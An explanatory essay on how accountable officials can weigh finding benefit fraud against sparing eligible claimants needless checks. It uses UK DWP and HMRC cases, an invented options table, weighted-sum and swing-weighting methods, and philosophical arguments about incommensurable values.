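# Presenting trade-offs between equally weighted objectives to accountable decision-makers

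## What are goals of equal standing, and why do they collide in fraud detection?

Public bodies often pursue two goals, or objectives, with a single decision. A benefits agency, for example, has to find the payments it makes in error and spare eligible people needless investigation. Two objectives have equal standing when no law, policy or person in charge has given one of them priority. Those responsible may not have compared the two and judged them equally valuable, and nobody has assigned either one a weight, the number by which an analyst multiplies a score on an objective before adding up the scores.

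Such decisions increasingly involve a decision-support system, software that informs a person's choice. In fraud detection, the software typically gives each claim a risk score. The *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes one such tool. The DWP uses the tool to screen requests for advances on Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. Advances are early payments that people can ask for while they wait for their first regular payment. The tool estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. Requests that score above a threshold go to DWP staff for review, as the legal magazine Counsel explains. A member of staff who does not see the score then approves or declines each one.

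That staff member decides on one request, but somebody else has to decide where to set the threshold, which data to use for the score, and what happens to a claimant after the software flags them. An option is one complete way of running the system, together with its results on every objective. An accountable decision-maker is a named person who has the authority to choose among the options, must explain the choice to others, and can face consequences for it.

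### How goals come to have equal standing

Two legal duties sometimes conflict. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) must pay benefits on time and in full, according to the *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The auditors also class any payment to a person who is not entitled to it as irregular, because it departs from what Parliament intended. If DWP withholds money while it checks a claim, it guards against an irregular payment, but it fails to pay on time if the claimant turns out to be eligible.

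In other cases, one goal is a duty and the other comes from a published charter. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that also pays Child Benefit, has to both reduce fraud and error and meet the standards of its Customer Charter, as the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) points out.

An instruction can also name both goals without ranking them. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee gave one in early 2026, after DWP gained powers to demand information from banks. In an announcement published on WiredGov as *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, the committee said it wanted DWP to use the powers "effectively and proportionately". It asked for a more ambitious cut in overpayments and warned against overreach, but did not say how much of one goal DWP should give up for the other.

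DWP's reasons for the Advances Model have the same form. The department says that checking by risk minimises the impact on legitimate claimants, optimises the use of taxpayers' money in running the control and optimises the control's effectiveness against fraud. No threshold can do all of this at once, because the impact on legitimate claimants is smallest when the software flags nobody and detection is greatest when it flags everybody. The Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), rejects both extremes because doing nothing would let fraudsters take money, while demanding evidence from every applicant would be inefficient and would add steps for all legitimate claimants. The department therefore has to operate somewhere in between, but the word "minimise" doesn't specify where.

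### The four outcomes of a check

A wrong claim is one that an agency pays although it is not due, whether through fraud or honest error. Once the software has sorted claims into those to check and those to leave, every claim falls under one of four outcomes:

- The claim is wrong and staff check it, so the agency finds it.
- The claim is wrong and nobody checks it, so the agency misses it and goes on paying.
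- The claimant is eligible and staff check the claim anyway.
- The claimant is eligible and the agency leaves them alone.

When the agency checks an eligible person, or suspends their payments without cause, that person bears a wrongful burden in lost income, lost time, stress or intrusion. The size of that burden depends on the procedure, so a count of eligible people checked does not measure it. DWP reports a median delay of one day for advances that its model flagged and its staff then approved. In its 2025 Child Benefit exercise, HMRC stopped payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and claimants told reporters about suddenly losing income and the strain of proving they were eligible. Michigan's MiDAS system, which worked without human involvement, accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment insurance fraud over two years. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) recounts that an audit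 later found 93% of the accusations wrong and that more than a thousand people went bankrupt.

The two goals collide because risk scores are imperfect. Wrong claims tend to score higher than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. In travel records, a mother who has spent four months abroad nursing a parent may look the same as one who has emigrated. If the agency lowers the threshold, it catches more wrong claims but also flags more eligible people. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

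Staff learn whether a claim is correct only by checking it. DWP therefore also sends them a random sample of the advances its model rated low-risk, to find wrong claims the model missed.

### Why most flagged people may be eligible

Suppose an agency pays 100,000 claims, 2,000 of them wrongly, and can run its system in four ways. For simplicity, each claim belongs to one person and is either owed in full or not owed at all.

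**Invented data: 100,000 claims, 2,000 of them wrong**

| Option | Wrong claims found | Wrong claims missed | Eligible people checked | Eligible people left alone | Total checks | Eligible share of those checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,600 | 400 | 4,400 | 93,600 | 6,000 | 73% |
| B | 1,200 | 800 | 1,800 | 96,200 | 3,000 | 60% |
| C | 700 | 1,300 | 300 | 97,700 | 1,000 | 30% |
| D | 900 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 97,000 | 1,900 | 53% |

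Under option A the software performs well by most standards, flagging 80% of the wrong claims and only about 4.5% of the eligible people. Yet nearly three in four of the people it flags are eligible, because eligible people outnumber wrong claims by 49 to 1, and 4.5% of the larger group is more than 80% of the smaller one. If 21,000 of the claims were wrong and the software flagged the same proportions of each group, eligible people would make up only about 17% of those flagged.

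How common wrong claims are depends on the benefit and on what counts as wrong. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that DWP overpays 2 in 100 State Pension claims and 3 in 100 claims for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. The figure is 21 in 100 for Universal Credit and 33 in 100 for Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners. These figures include claims where the claimant was entitled to part of the money. When DWP reviewed Universal Credit claims, it found that only 7% of claimants failed the eligibility rules altogether. Many of the other overpaid claimants were therefore eligible but received too much.

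HMRC opened about 23,800 enquiries into Child Benefit claimants whom travel records had marked as absent from the country for more than 12 weeks. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that about 23,700 of these cases had closed by late July 2026. Some 14,400 of the claimants were eligible and 9,300, or 39%, were not. The travel records were directly relevant to the rule on absence, yet about six in ten of these claimants lost their payments for a time even though they qualified.

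Even the 9,300 people counted as ineligible may include some who were eligible, because HMRC ends payments to anyone who does not reply to the letter. The count was 9,600 in March and fell by 300 over the next four months, while HMRC was reconsidering decisions that claimants had challenged.

Agencies often describe performance as an improvement on chance. DWP says its Advances Model is 2.9 times as effective as a random control sample at identifying fraudulent requests. A multiple like this does not show how many of the flagged claims come from eligible people. If 2 in 100 claims are wrong and a tool finds wrong claims at three times the rate of random selection, 6 in every 100 claims it flags are wrong and the other 94 belong to eligible people.

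### Wrong claims by honest people

A person whose claim is wrong may not have been dishonest. DWP sorts overpayments by cause. It records fraud where a claimant gave wrong information or failed to report a change and could reasonably have understood the effect on the claim, and where there are grounds to at least suspect intent. It records claimant error where there is no such suspicion, and official error where officials made the mistake. In 2025-26 the estimates were £6.8 billion for fraud, £2.0 billion for claimant error and £1.1 billion for official error, so nearly a third of the money overpaid involved no suspected fraud. The estimate for State Pension fraud rounds to zero.

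The borders between these categories are debatable. The National Audit Office objects that DWP sometimes blames claimants for not declaring income from other benefits when its own records already hold the information. DWP also excludes from its headline estimate any Personal Independence Payment overpayments to people whom it could not reasonably expect to know that they should report a change. These came to £1,030 million in 2025-26, compared with £660 million in the headline figure for that benefit. DWP now accepts that, after issuing flawed guidance, it wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as overpaid, some of whom it pursued for debt.

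"Wrong claims found" in the table counts corrected payments, and an unknown share of these involve people who misunderstood a form or whose case an official mishandled. MiDAS did not distinguish between fraud and innocent mistakes, as Gilman notes, and its operators demanded penalties of 400 percent. Neither of the table's two main columns includes harsh treatment of honest people whose claims are wrong, because the wrongful burden covers only eligible people. An agency that cares about such treatment needs to record it separately.

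### Real conflicts and avoidable ones

One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, B would dominate an option that found 1,100 wrong claims and checked 2,000 eligible people, because B finds more wrong claims and checks fewer eligible people. No option in the table dominates another. Ranked from most to fewest, the order is A, B, D, C both for wrong claims found and for eligible people checked. In any pair, therefore, one option finds more wrong claims and the other checks fewer eligible people.

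The options that no other option dominates make up the Pareto frontier. The objectives conflict along this frontier because any move that improves one worsens the other. The exchange rate is the number of additional eligible people the agency checks for each additional wrong claim it finds. If the agency moves from B to A, it finds 400 more wrong claims and checks 2,600 more eligible people, a rate of 6.5 to 1. The calculation doesn't show whether finding the additional wrong claims justifies checking the additional eligible people.

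Some conflicts are avoidable because an agency can sometimes improve on one objective without losing on the other, for example by improving its data. The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) describes how HMRC "cleans" the datasets behind its tax investigations, which reduces false positives (correct cases that the software wrongly flags) and makes real anomalies easier to detect.

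An extra check can have a similar effect. In a 2024 pilot of the Child Benefit exercise, HMRC staff checked the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for signs of a continuing British job before they contacted anyone. This led them to drop 12% of the travel-data matches, and those families kept receiving their money. In the larger 2025 rollout, HMRC moved the PAYE check to the end of the process, after it had suspended payment. The National Audit Office estimates that HMRC confirmed 54% of the matches it investigated as ineligible in the pilot and 38% in the rollout. The auditors caution that the two stages are hard to compare. The rollout also used five years of travel records where the pilot had used one, and HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. The lack of an early PAYE check probably explains part of the fall,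 but nobody has measured how much.

HMRC has since restored an early PAYE check and narrowed its selection of cases. Marks writes that these changes raise the proportion of ineligible people among those investigated and reduce the impact on eligible ones. That is good evidence of better targeting, but it doesn't prove that HMRC still finds as many wrong claims. A payroll record is an imperfect sign of residence, and a check that clears some people who really have moved abroad would lower the number of wrong claims found even as the proportion rose. Option C, for example, has the highest proportion of wrong claims among its checks, 70%, but finds the fewest wrong claims overall. We can call a conflict avoidable only if we know how many wrong claims are found with and without the change, and how many eligible people are checked.

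### Staff time as a third objective

HMRC moved the PAYE check mainly because of staffing. It had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they were not available in time, and it judged the payroll records too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Dropping the early check looks like a pure loss when only two objectives are considered. But it saves skilled staff time, and if that is also an objective, the version with the check no longer dominates. Whether a conflict is avoidable therefore depends on which objectives are considered.

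In the invented example, staff time has the opposite effect. An agency with enough staff for 2,000 checks can run C or D, but not A or B. Its managers might sincerely defend C as the considerate choice, even though the budget had already ruled out A and B. A column for total checks makes this constraint visible.

The National Audit Office observes that departments have not always provided enough staff to review the payments their tools flag. It advises them to investigate the "right number" of risky cases, by which it means the number that maximises savings. This standard includes the money recovered and the cost of recovering it but not the burden on eligible people, so an agency that adopts it gives saving money priority over its other goal, limiting that burden.

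## Why does giving each goal half the weight not settle the choice?

Even when neither goal has priority, giving each one half the weight and adopting the highest-scoring option does not settle the choice. An analyst can give two goals equal weight in several ways, and in the invented example each way leads to a different option.

### The weighted sum

Most techniques for comparing options on several objectives rest on a weighted sum, according to McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*. With two objectives, the formula is:

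total = (w₁ × score on objective 1) + (w₂ × score on objective 2)

The option with the highest total wins. The weights usually add up to 1, so equal weights are ½ and ½.

A weight of ½ has no meaning until somebody has fixed the scales, because a weight multiplies a score and its effect depends on the units of that score. If an analyst measures distance in metres instead of kilometres, the scores become 1,000 times as large, which changes the total as much as multiplying the weight by 1,000 would. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* points out that the weights therefore have to be proportional to the relative value of one unit on each scale.

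In the fraud example, let one point on the first scale stand for k₁ wrong claims found, and one point on the second for k₂ eligible people checked. Each additional wrong claim found then adds w₁/k₁ to the total, and each additional eligible person checked subtracts w₂/k₂. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the number of eligible people checked that would exactly cancel out one wrong claim found:

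implied exchange rate = (w₁ / k₁) ÷ (w₂ / k₂)

Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, uses the term "value trade-off" for how much an agency must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another. Equal weights cancel, leaving an implied exchange rate of k₂/k₁, so the scales alone determine how many needless checks the agency will accept for each wrong claim it finds.

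### Three equal weightings

One way to weight the goals equally is to subtract the number of eligible people checked from the number of wrong claims found. Another is to subtract the share of eligible people checked from the share of wrong claims found. Statisticians call this Youden's index and often use it to judge diagnostic tests. A third is to rescale each objective so that the worst option on the list scores 0 and the best scores 1, then add the two scores.

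The table leaves out the factor of ½, which is the same for every option and doesn't affect the ranking.

**Three totals with equal weights (highest in bold)**

| Option | Raw counts | Rates, in percentage points | Rescaled from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2,800 | **75.5** | 1.00 |
| B | −600 | 58.2 | **1.19** |
| C | **400** | 34.7 | 1.00 |
| D | −100 | 44.0 | 1.05 |
| Implied exchange rate | 1 | 49 | 4.6 |

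With equal weights on raw counts, finding one wrong claim offsets checking one eligible person, so the implied exchange rate is 1 eligible person per wrong claim. With rates, the full scales cover 2,000 wrong claims and 98,000 eligible people, so the exchange rate is 98,000 / 2,000, or 49. On the rescaled version, the scales cover only the range of the options, which runs from 700 to 1,600 wrong claims found and from 300 to 4,400 eligible people checked, so the exchange rate is 4,100 / 900, or about 4.6.

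Moving from C to B means checking 3 more eligible people for each additional wrong claim found, and moving from B to A means checking 6.5 more. C therefore wins when the implied rate is below 3, B wins when it is between 3 and 6.5, and A wins when it is above 6.5.

Raw counts give every person equal weight, rates correct for the different sizes of the two groups, and rescaling gives both objectives the same range. But none of these calculations accounts for what a needless check does to a claimant or what a missed wrong claim costs the public.

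The rate of 49 comes entirely from how rare wrong claims are. If we count every overpaid claim as wrong, the exchange rate is 49 for the State Pension, where DWP estimates that 2 in 100 claims are overpaid, and about 3.8 for Universal Credit, where it estimates 21 in 100. Relative to finding a wrong claim, a needless check would then count 13 times as heavily in Universal Credit as in the State Pension, even if the check were identical.

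### How an unwanted option changes the winner

Suppose a consultant adds option E, which finds 1,800 wrong claims and checks 18,200 eligible people. No other option dominates E, because E finds the most wrong claims. But E finds only 200 more wrong claims than A and checks 13,800 more eligible people, or 69 for each additional wrong claim.

E widens the range of wrong claims found to 1,100 and the range of eligible people checked to 17,900. Under equal weights, one wrong claim found therefore counts as much as about 16.3 eligible people checked, up from 4.6. On the new scales A totals 1.59, B 1.37, D 1.14, and C and E 1.00 each. A has replaced B as the winner, although neither A nor B has changed and E has tied for last place.

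This is a defect because E contains no information about whether A is better than B. That still depends on whether 6.5 needless checks are worth making to find one more wrong claim. Someone who thought they were not has no reason to change their mind when a much more intrusive option is added to the list. An official defending A would have to explain that it beat B only because of an option that nobody wanted. The method is also easy to manipulate, since whoever draws up the list can change the result by adding an extreme option at either end.

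Removing dominated options first solves only part of the problem. An option that found 700 wrong claims and checked 18,200 eligible people would be dominated by every other option. If the analyst left it on the list in place of E, the implied rate would rise to almost 20 and A would again win. Removing dominated options prevents this mistake, but E would stay on the list.

Another remedy is to fix the ends of each scale without looking at the options. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, calls this a global scale. The ends of a local scale are instead the best and worst options listed. The calculation by rates already uses a global scale, and A still wins when E is added. A global scale makes the result stable, but whoever chooses its ends also sets the exchange rate. With scales of 0 to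 2,000 wrong claims and 0 to 10,000 eligible people, equal weights imply a rate of 5 and B wins. If the second scale runs to 98,000, the rate is 49 and A wins.

### Why no weights select option D

D is on the frontier, but no choice of weights gives it the highest total. Moving from C to D finds 200 more wrong claims and checks 700 more eligible people, so D beats C only if the exchange rate implied by the weights is above 3.5 needless checks per wrong claim found. Moving from D to B finds 300 more wrong claims and checks 800 more eligible people, so D beats B only if the rate is below about 2.7. No rate meets both conditions. Anyone willing to accept 3.5 needless checks per wrong claim to move from C to D should also accept about 2.7 to move on to B.

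Options like D occur in practice. In the 1970s, Hammond and Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate 80 types of bullet for the Denver police on how reliably they stopped an attacker and how badly they injured people. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, counted eight bullets that no other bullet dominated. McClelland found only three that any set of weights could select. If Dawes and McClelland used the same ratings, the other five were like D.

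An agency could do better than D on average by running B on a random 40% of claims and C on the other 60%. It would expect to find (0.4 × 1,200) + (0.6 × 700) = 900 wrong claims, as many as D. It would expect to check (0.4 × 1,800) + (0.6 × 300) = 900 eligible people, 100 fewer than D.

The lottery is troubling because it could treat two people with identical circumstances and risk scores differently. Only one would face a check and perhaps a delayed payment. The agency could reply that everybody had the same chance, as with DWP's random checks of low-risk advances. But those checks reveal what the model missed, whereas the lottery would only reduce the number of checks. If a claimant asked why staff had picked her claim and not her neighbour's, the official could not point to anything in her case that explained it. Somebody who thinks equal treatment is worth 100 additional checks can reasonably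 prefer D to the mixture, but a weighted sum of the two original objectives cannot express that preference.

The result also depends on counting every needless check the same. Suppose staff can handle 2,000 checks promptly, but under A and B a backlog makes each check twice as burdensome. If the decision-maker accepts four prompt checks of eligible people for each wrong claim found, D then beats A, B and C. Simple versions of the weighted sum assume that value rises in a straight line with the count, while fuller versions allow for curves. Adding the scores also assumes that the criteria do not interact in value, as Morton and Fasolo warn in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA*. Rules that set limits instead of weights can also select D.

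### Swing weighting

Decision analysts' standard fix for weights that ignore the scales is swing weighting. People weigh the difference between the worst and best options on each objective, called the swing, instead of the objective in the abstract. The method comes from a tradition shaped by two textbooks, Keeney and Raiffa (1976) and von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1986).

*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), which supplements the British Treasury's Green Book on appraising policies, sets out the procedure for a workshop of decision-makers and experts:

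1. On each criterion, score the worst option 0 and the best 100, and place the others in between.
2. Ask which criterion has the swing that matters most, and give it a weight of 100.
3. Compare every other swing with that one. A swing that matters half as much gets a weight of 50.
4. Multiply the scores by the weights and add them up.
5. Change the weights and scores to see whether the ranking holds.

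The guidance says that weights must not come from the importance of the criteria alone, and gives the example of buying a family car. Most buyers would call safety highly important, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety hardly helps them choose and should get a low weight. Likewise, if a benefits agency considers sparing eligible people as important as finding wrong claims, that general judgement doesn't show how much it is worth to cut needless checks from 4,400 to 300.

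In swing weighting with options A to D, the decision-maker compares finding 900 more wrong claims with sparing 4,100 eligible people a check. If she thinks the two are worth the same, she gives them equal weights, the implied exchange rate is 4.6 and B wins. The arithmetic is the same as before, but she has now looked at both quantities and can explain why she thinks they balance. If she thinks sparing the 4,100 people is worth only 60% as much as finding the 900 claims, the rate rises to about 7.6 and A wins.

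When E joins the list, the swings become 1,100 wrong claims and 17,900 eligible people. Someone who thought finding 900 wrong claims was as important as sparing 4,100 eligible people would value the second swing much more than the first. To stay consistent, she would have to put about 22% of the weight on finding wrong claims and 78% on sparing eligible people. B then wins again, because the new weights preserve her exchange rate and E no longer affects the choice between A and B.

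This works only if people revise their weights when the ranges change. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports that when people were asked directly how important each attribute was, their answers did not change with the range. An analyst who collects importance ratings once and reuses them for a different list of options is therefore back to using weights that ignore the ranges. The Green Book supplement excludes "simple scoring and weighting" from acceptable methods because it cannot fully examine trade-offs.

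Swing weighting still needs a person or group willing to make the comparison. In a workshop, the facilitator looks for consensus and records disagreements so that analysts can test whether they affect the result. They can. In the guidance's own illustration, a different option wins when the weight on one criterion rises from 50% to 60% and the other weights fall slightly. In our agency, an official who set the exchange rate at 5 would choose B and one who set it at 8 would choose A, and both would be making a considered judgement.

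### Dawes's case for equal weights

The best argument for equal weights comes from research on prediction. Dawes compared "proper" linear models, whose weights a statistician fits to the data, with "improper" ones, whose weights are chosen another way, such as by intuition or by making them all equal. The improper models did surprisingly well.

In one case, Dawes used test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of students' earlier college to predict how professors would later rate graduate students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings (1 would be perfect and 0 useless), though Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison. A fitted model, tested on students whose data had not set its weights, reached 0.38, and equal weights reached 0.48. Equal weights also beat the average human judge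 in all five studies that Dawes compiled, including this one, and beat a fitted model in three of the four that tested one on new data.

Dawes gives two main reasons for this success. Fitted weights are unstable when data are scarce, and he suggests they need 15 or 20 observations per variable before they do better than equal weights. Predictions also change little when the weights change, provided each weight has the right sign and the variables aren't negatively correlated. Even if two variables, X and Y, are uncorrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80.

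His best-known example, an even simpler rule, predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Among 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, cites the rule as a crude formula that fits the evidence. Like the raw-count total for options A to D, it subtracts one number from another without adjusting the scales.

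Dawes's findings apply to the risk score used in fraud detection, but not to the threshold. A score that adds up several warning signs with equal weights might predict wrong claims about as well as a more elaborate model, and an agency could test this by comparing the predictions with the results of its checks. After a year of running option B, the agency could also count the wrong claims it found and the eligible people it checked, but it could not work out from those counts how many needless checks one wrong claim is worth. No later observation can correct that exchange rate in the way that poor predictions can expose a poor choice of weights in the score.

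Scales matter in prediction too. Dawes says that adding incomparable variables, such as test scores and grade averages, would be "nonsensical" unless the analyst first standardises them by expressing each relative to its spread. A forecaster can justify that step by testing whether the predictions are accurate, but the agency has no equivalent test for the scales it uses to compare objectives.

### Why the statistical argument fails for choices

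Even when a decision-maker has definite weights in mind, equal weights are a poor substitute for them if the options involve real trade-offs. Dawes's result holds when the variables are not negatively correlated. For example, good test scores tend to go with good grades, so it matters little which counts for more. But along the frontier, a better score on one objective goes with a worse score on the other, so the correlation is negative. McClelland reports a correlation of −0.98 between the two desirable qualities of the Denver bullets, and the correlation between wrong claims found and eligible people spared is also −0.98 for options A to D.

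A decision also differs from a set of predictions because the agency has to pick one option. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, illustrate this with eight imaginary cars, each scored on four attributes. They remove the dominated cars, which leaves four, and suppose that the buyer puts 40% of the weight on each of the first two attributes and 10% on each of the others. Totals under her weights and under equal weights correlate at 0.90, which would be excellent for a forecast. Yet choosing by equal weights gives her the wrong car, and by her own standards she loses 17% of the value she could have had.

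How much value equal weights lose depends on how sharp the trade-off is. McClelland calculates that if some options come close to the maximum on both objectives, equal weights secure at least 92% of the available value, whatever the true weights are. When every gain on one objective brings a nearly equal loss on the other, equal weights can lose almost half. He suggests that ranking the objectives by importance and deriving weights from the ranks may be accurate enough for most decisions, and Stillwell and Edwards also recommend rank-based weights. This is little use to an agency whose two goals have equal standing, because nobody has ranked them. The losses are also measured against a decision-maker's true weights, which nobody in such an agency has stated.

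Denver used equal weights in a bitter dispute over police bullets. The police chief wanted hollow-point bullets because he thought the existing ones did not stop attackers reliably. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that the new bullets would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers which qualities mattered and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on them. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones. The bullet with the highest score stopped attackers more effectively than the standard bullet and was less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it.

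Dawes presents this as a success, and separating the experts' facts from the policymakers' values clearly helped. But the new bullet dominated the old one, so the city needed no weights to know it was an improvement, only to choose it over the other undominated bullets. McClelland's reanalysis, which scores each quality from 0 to 1 across the bullets, shows that this compromise bullet ranks first only if stopping attackers gets between 33% and 54% of the weight. At 55%, the city would have bought the bullet that was best at stopping attackers and worst for injuries.

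## What can be done when no weight is agreed?

Denver's policymakers accepted equal weights because they could not agree on any others. Many philosophers doubt that correct weights always exist. An agency that cannot agree on weights does not need to settle that question before it acts, because it can rule out some options without an exact exchange rate between the objectives, and several rules select an option without any weights.

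### Must there be a common measure?

Two goals can be equally important even though the options that serve them are not equally good. Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability* (2017), thinks that several writers have confused the two. People who say that finding wrong claims and sparing eligible people matter equally are comparing the goals in general, and have not yet said whether option A, which finds 1,600 wrong claims and checks 4,400 eligible people, is better than option B, which finds 1,200 and checks 1,800.

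Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, calls two values incommensurable when no single unit measures both. Such values can still be compared. No unit measures both public money and a family's anxiety, yet most people would delay one family's payment by an hour to stop a large fraud. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the same word for a deeper problem, in which two options are not equally good but neither is better. The economist Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls such a pair unranked, which avoids the ambiguity.

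The usual case for unranked pairs is what Chang named the small-improvement argument. In Raz's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts, a person thinks neither a career as a lawyer nor one as a clarinettist is better, and a slightly improved legal career does not change her mind. The same steps apply to an official comparing A with B:

1. The official has studied both options and judges that neither is better.
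2. An improved version of A, called A+, finds 1,610 wrong claims and still checks 4,400 eligible people. A+ is better than A.
3. The official does not think A+ is better than B. Ten more wrong claims don't settle whether 2,600 additional needless checks are acceptable.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equally good.

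An official with an exact exchange rate between needless checks and wrong claims found could not accept both the first step and the third. A and B tie only if finding one wrong claim is worth 6.5 needless checks. At that rate, the ten extra claims found under A+ are worth 65 checks, which puts A+ ahead.

Critics offer other explanations for the official's judgements. One option may be better without her knowing which, and research into what a stopped payment does to a family might then reveal a hidden exchange rate. Or "better" may be vague, in which case an agency can't settle the question by research, just as counting a man's hairs doesn't settle whether he is bald. The philosopher John Broome takes this second view. He relies on the principle that the slightest asymmetry in favour of one option makes it better, as the slightest difference in weight tips a pair of scales. Chang replies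 that this principle is plausible only for qualities that, like weight, can be measured by numbers.

The improvement doesn't have to be small. Boot imagines a health budget that can treat 500 of 1,000 patients. Treating the 500 sickest would give each the equivalent of one extra healthy year, while treating the other 500 would give each two. Boot thinks neither policy is better, and that this could remain true even if the second produced 2,000 healthy years in total instead of 1,000. He cites a study by Erik Nord in which people weighed help for the sickest against the total health benefit, and the weights implied by their answers differed by a factor of 70. If officials' exchange rates in the fraud example ranged as widely, from 1 to 70, some would choose C, others B or A, and an official at 70 would even choose E, which checks 18,200 eligible people. Boot accepts that such disagreement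 doesn't prove there is no right answer.

In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) proposes that options like A and B are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She uses a chain of small changes to argue that they are still comparable. A version of A that checks 4,400 eligible people but finds only 700 wrong claims is plainly comparable with B, because B dominates it. Adding one wrong claim found at a time, up to 1,600, turns this version into A. Chang holds that such a small change, on one goal only, cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so B must be comparable with every version in the chain, including A.

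Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning relies on the vagueness of "comparable". A similar chain would show that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Elson grants that Chang recognised the problem, but thinks her defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument.

The dispute affects what the official can say in her defence. Chang believes that people can justify choosing between options that are on a par, but not between incomparable ones. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, explains how with the example of someone torn between accountancy and music. She commits herself to being a person who puts security first, or art, and the commitment gives her a new reason to choose. That works well for a career, where the person who makes the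 commitment also lives with the result. An official who commits an agency to A instead of B imposes 2,600 more needless checks on other people, so she also needs the authority to make that commitment.

### What a choice reveals

Others argue that an agency has an exchange rate even if no one has stated it, because its choices reveal one. This idea comes from revealed preference theory, which economists use to infer what consumers prefer from what they buy. An agency that runs B instead of A or C is acting as if its exchange rate were between 3 and 6.5, because a weighted sum would put B first only in that range.

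An agency that ignores these implied rates can do worse on both goals than it needs to. Suppose it pays two benefits, each with options A to D, and runs A for one and C for the other. Altogether it finds 2,300 wrong claims and checks 4,700 eligible people. If it ran B for both, it would find more wrong claims (2,400) and check fewer eligible people (3,600). This is because the agency checks 6.5 eligible people for each additional wrong claim it finds in one benefit but refuses to check 3 in the other. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as a check that does more harm to people on one of the benefits. If there isn't, the agency should bring the two rates together.

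But an exchange rate inferred from one choice may not reflect anyone's judgement. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that the person may have preferred the option all along, picked it arbitrarily from an unranked pair, or formed a preference through further deliberation. Revealed preference theory can't identify the arbitrary pick, because it assumes that, for any two options, people either prefer one or are indifferent.

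Compromise also breaks the link between the option chosen and the exchange rates officials hold. If one official has a rate of 2 and wants C, and another has a rate of 8 and wants A, they may settle on B. B implies a rate between 3 and 6.5, which neither of them accepts. An agency that chose D would reveal no rate, because no weights select D.

*Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) gives two further reasons for caution. People often have to choose before they have finished judging, so an official who must set the threshold by Friday may choose B without a settled view. Preferences can also depend on how a choice comes about and who makes it. An official might run A if Parliament had voted for it but refuse to impose it on her own authority. A rate inferred from one of these choices would wrongly predict the other.

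Without any exchange rate, however, an agency can gradually end up with a worse system. Suppose its managers consider A and B unranked. They replace A with a slightly worse version of B that finds 1,190 wrong claims and checks 1,850 eligible people. The next year they replace that with a slightly worse version of A that finds 1,590 and checks 4,450. Each change seems acceptable when they make it, but A dominates the system they now have.

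According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome answers this problem by arguing that anyone who chooses one option over another has also rejected every worse version of the rejected option. They may change their mind later only by disowning the earlier choice. In practice, the managers should record why they moved from A to B and not return to anything like A without saying what was wrong with those reasons.

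### Burdens as limits

Under an exchange rate, finding enough wrong claims can outweigh the harm of a needless check. On a rights-based view, an agency must not impose certain wrongful burdens on people, whatever it would gain. Robert Nozick made the general argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he described rights as "side constraints" on action. A court may not knowingly convict an innocent person, even if the conviction would deter many crimes. Likewise, an agency might have no right to stop an eligible mother's income because of a travel record alone, however many wrong claims the practice uncovered.

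On this view, the agency begins with what it owes each claimant. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson imagines someone who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks it would be incoherent for this person to compare the overall value of her mother and her friend, and that ordinary moral thinking focuses on what she owes each of them. Chang replies that people sometimes have to make such comparisons, and an agency setting a threshold seems to have to make them too.

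The main objection is that any checking burdens some eligible people. Even under Option C, the least burdensome of the four, the agency checks 300 of them. If eligible people had a right never to face a needless check, the agency could not check anyone, so it would pay every wrong claim. It could not even check random samples to find out how common wrong claims are.

A defender can reply that the right forbids only certain kinds of treatment, not all checks. It might forbid an agency from stopping payments before a member of staff has examined the evidence, or from imposing a penalty before the claimant has had a chance to respond. Such a right would have ruled out HMRC's practice of suspending Child Benefit as soon as it opened an enquiry, and Michigan's automated fraud accusations. It would probably allow the one-day median delay that DWP reports for flagged advances. But if all four options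 use a permitted procedure, the right does not help the official choose among them.

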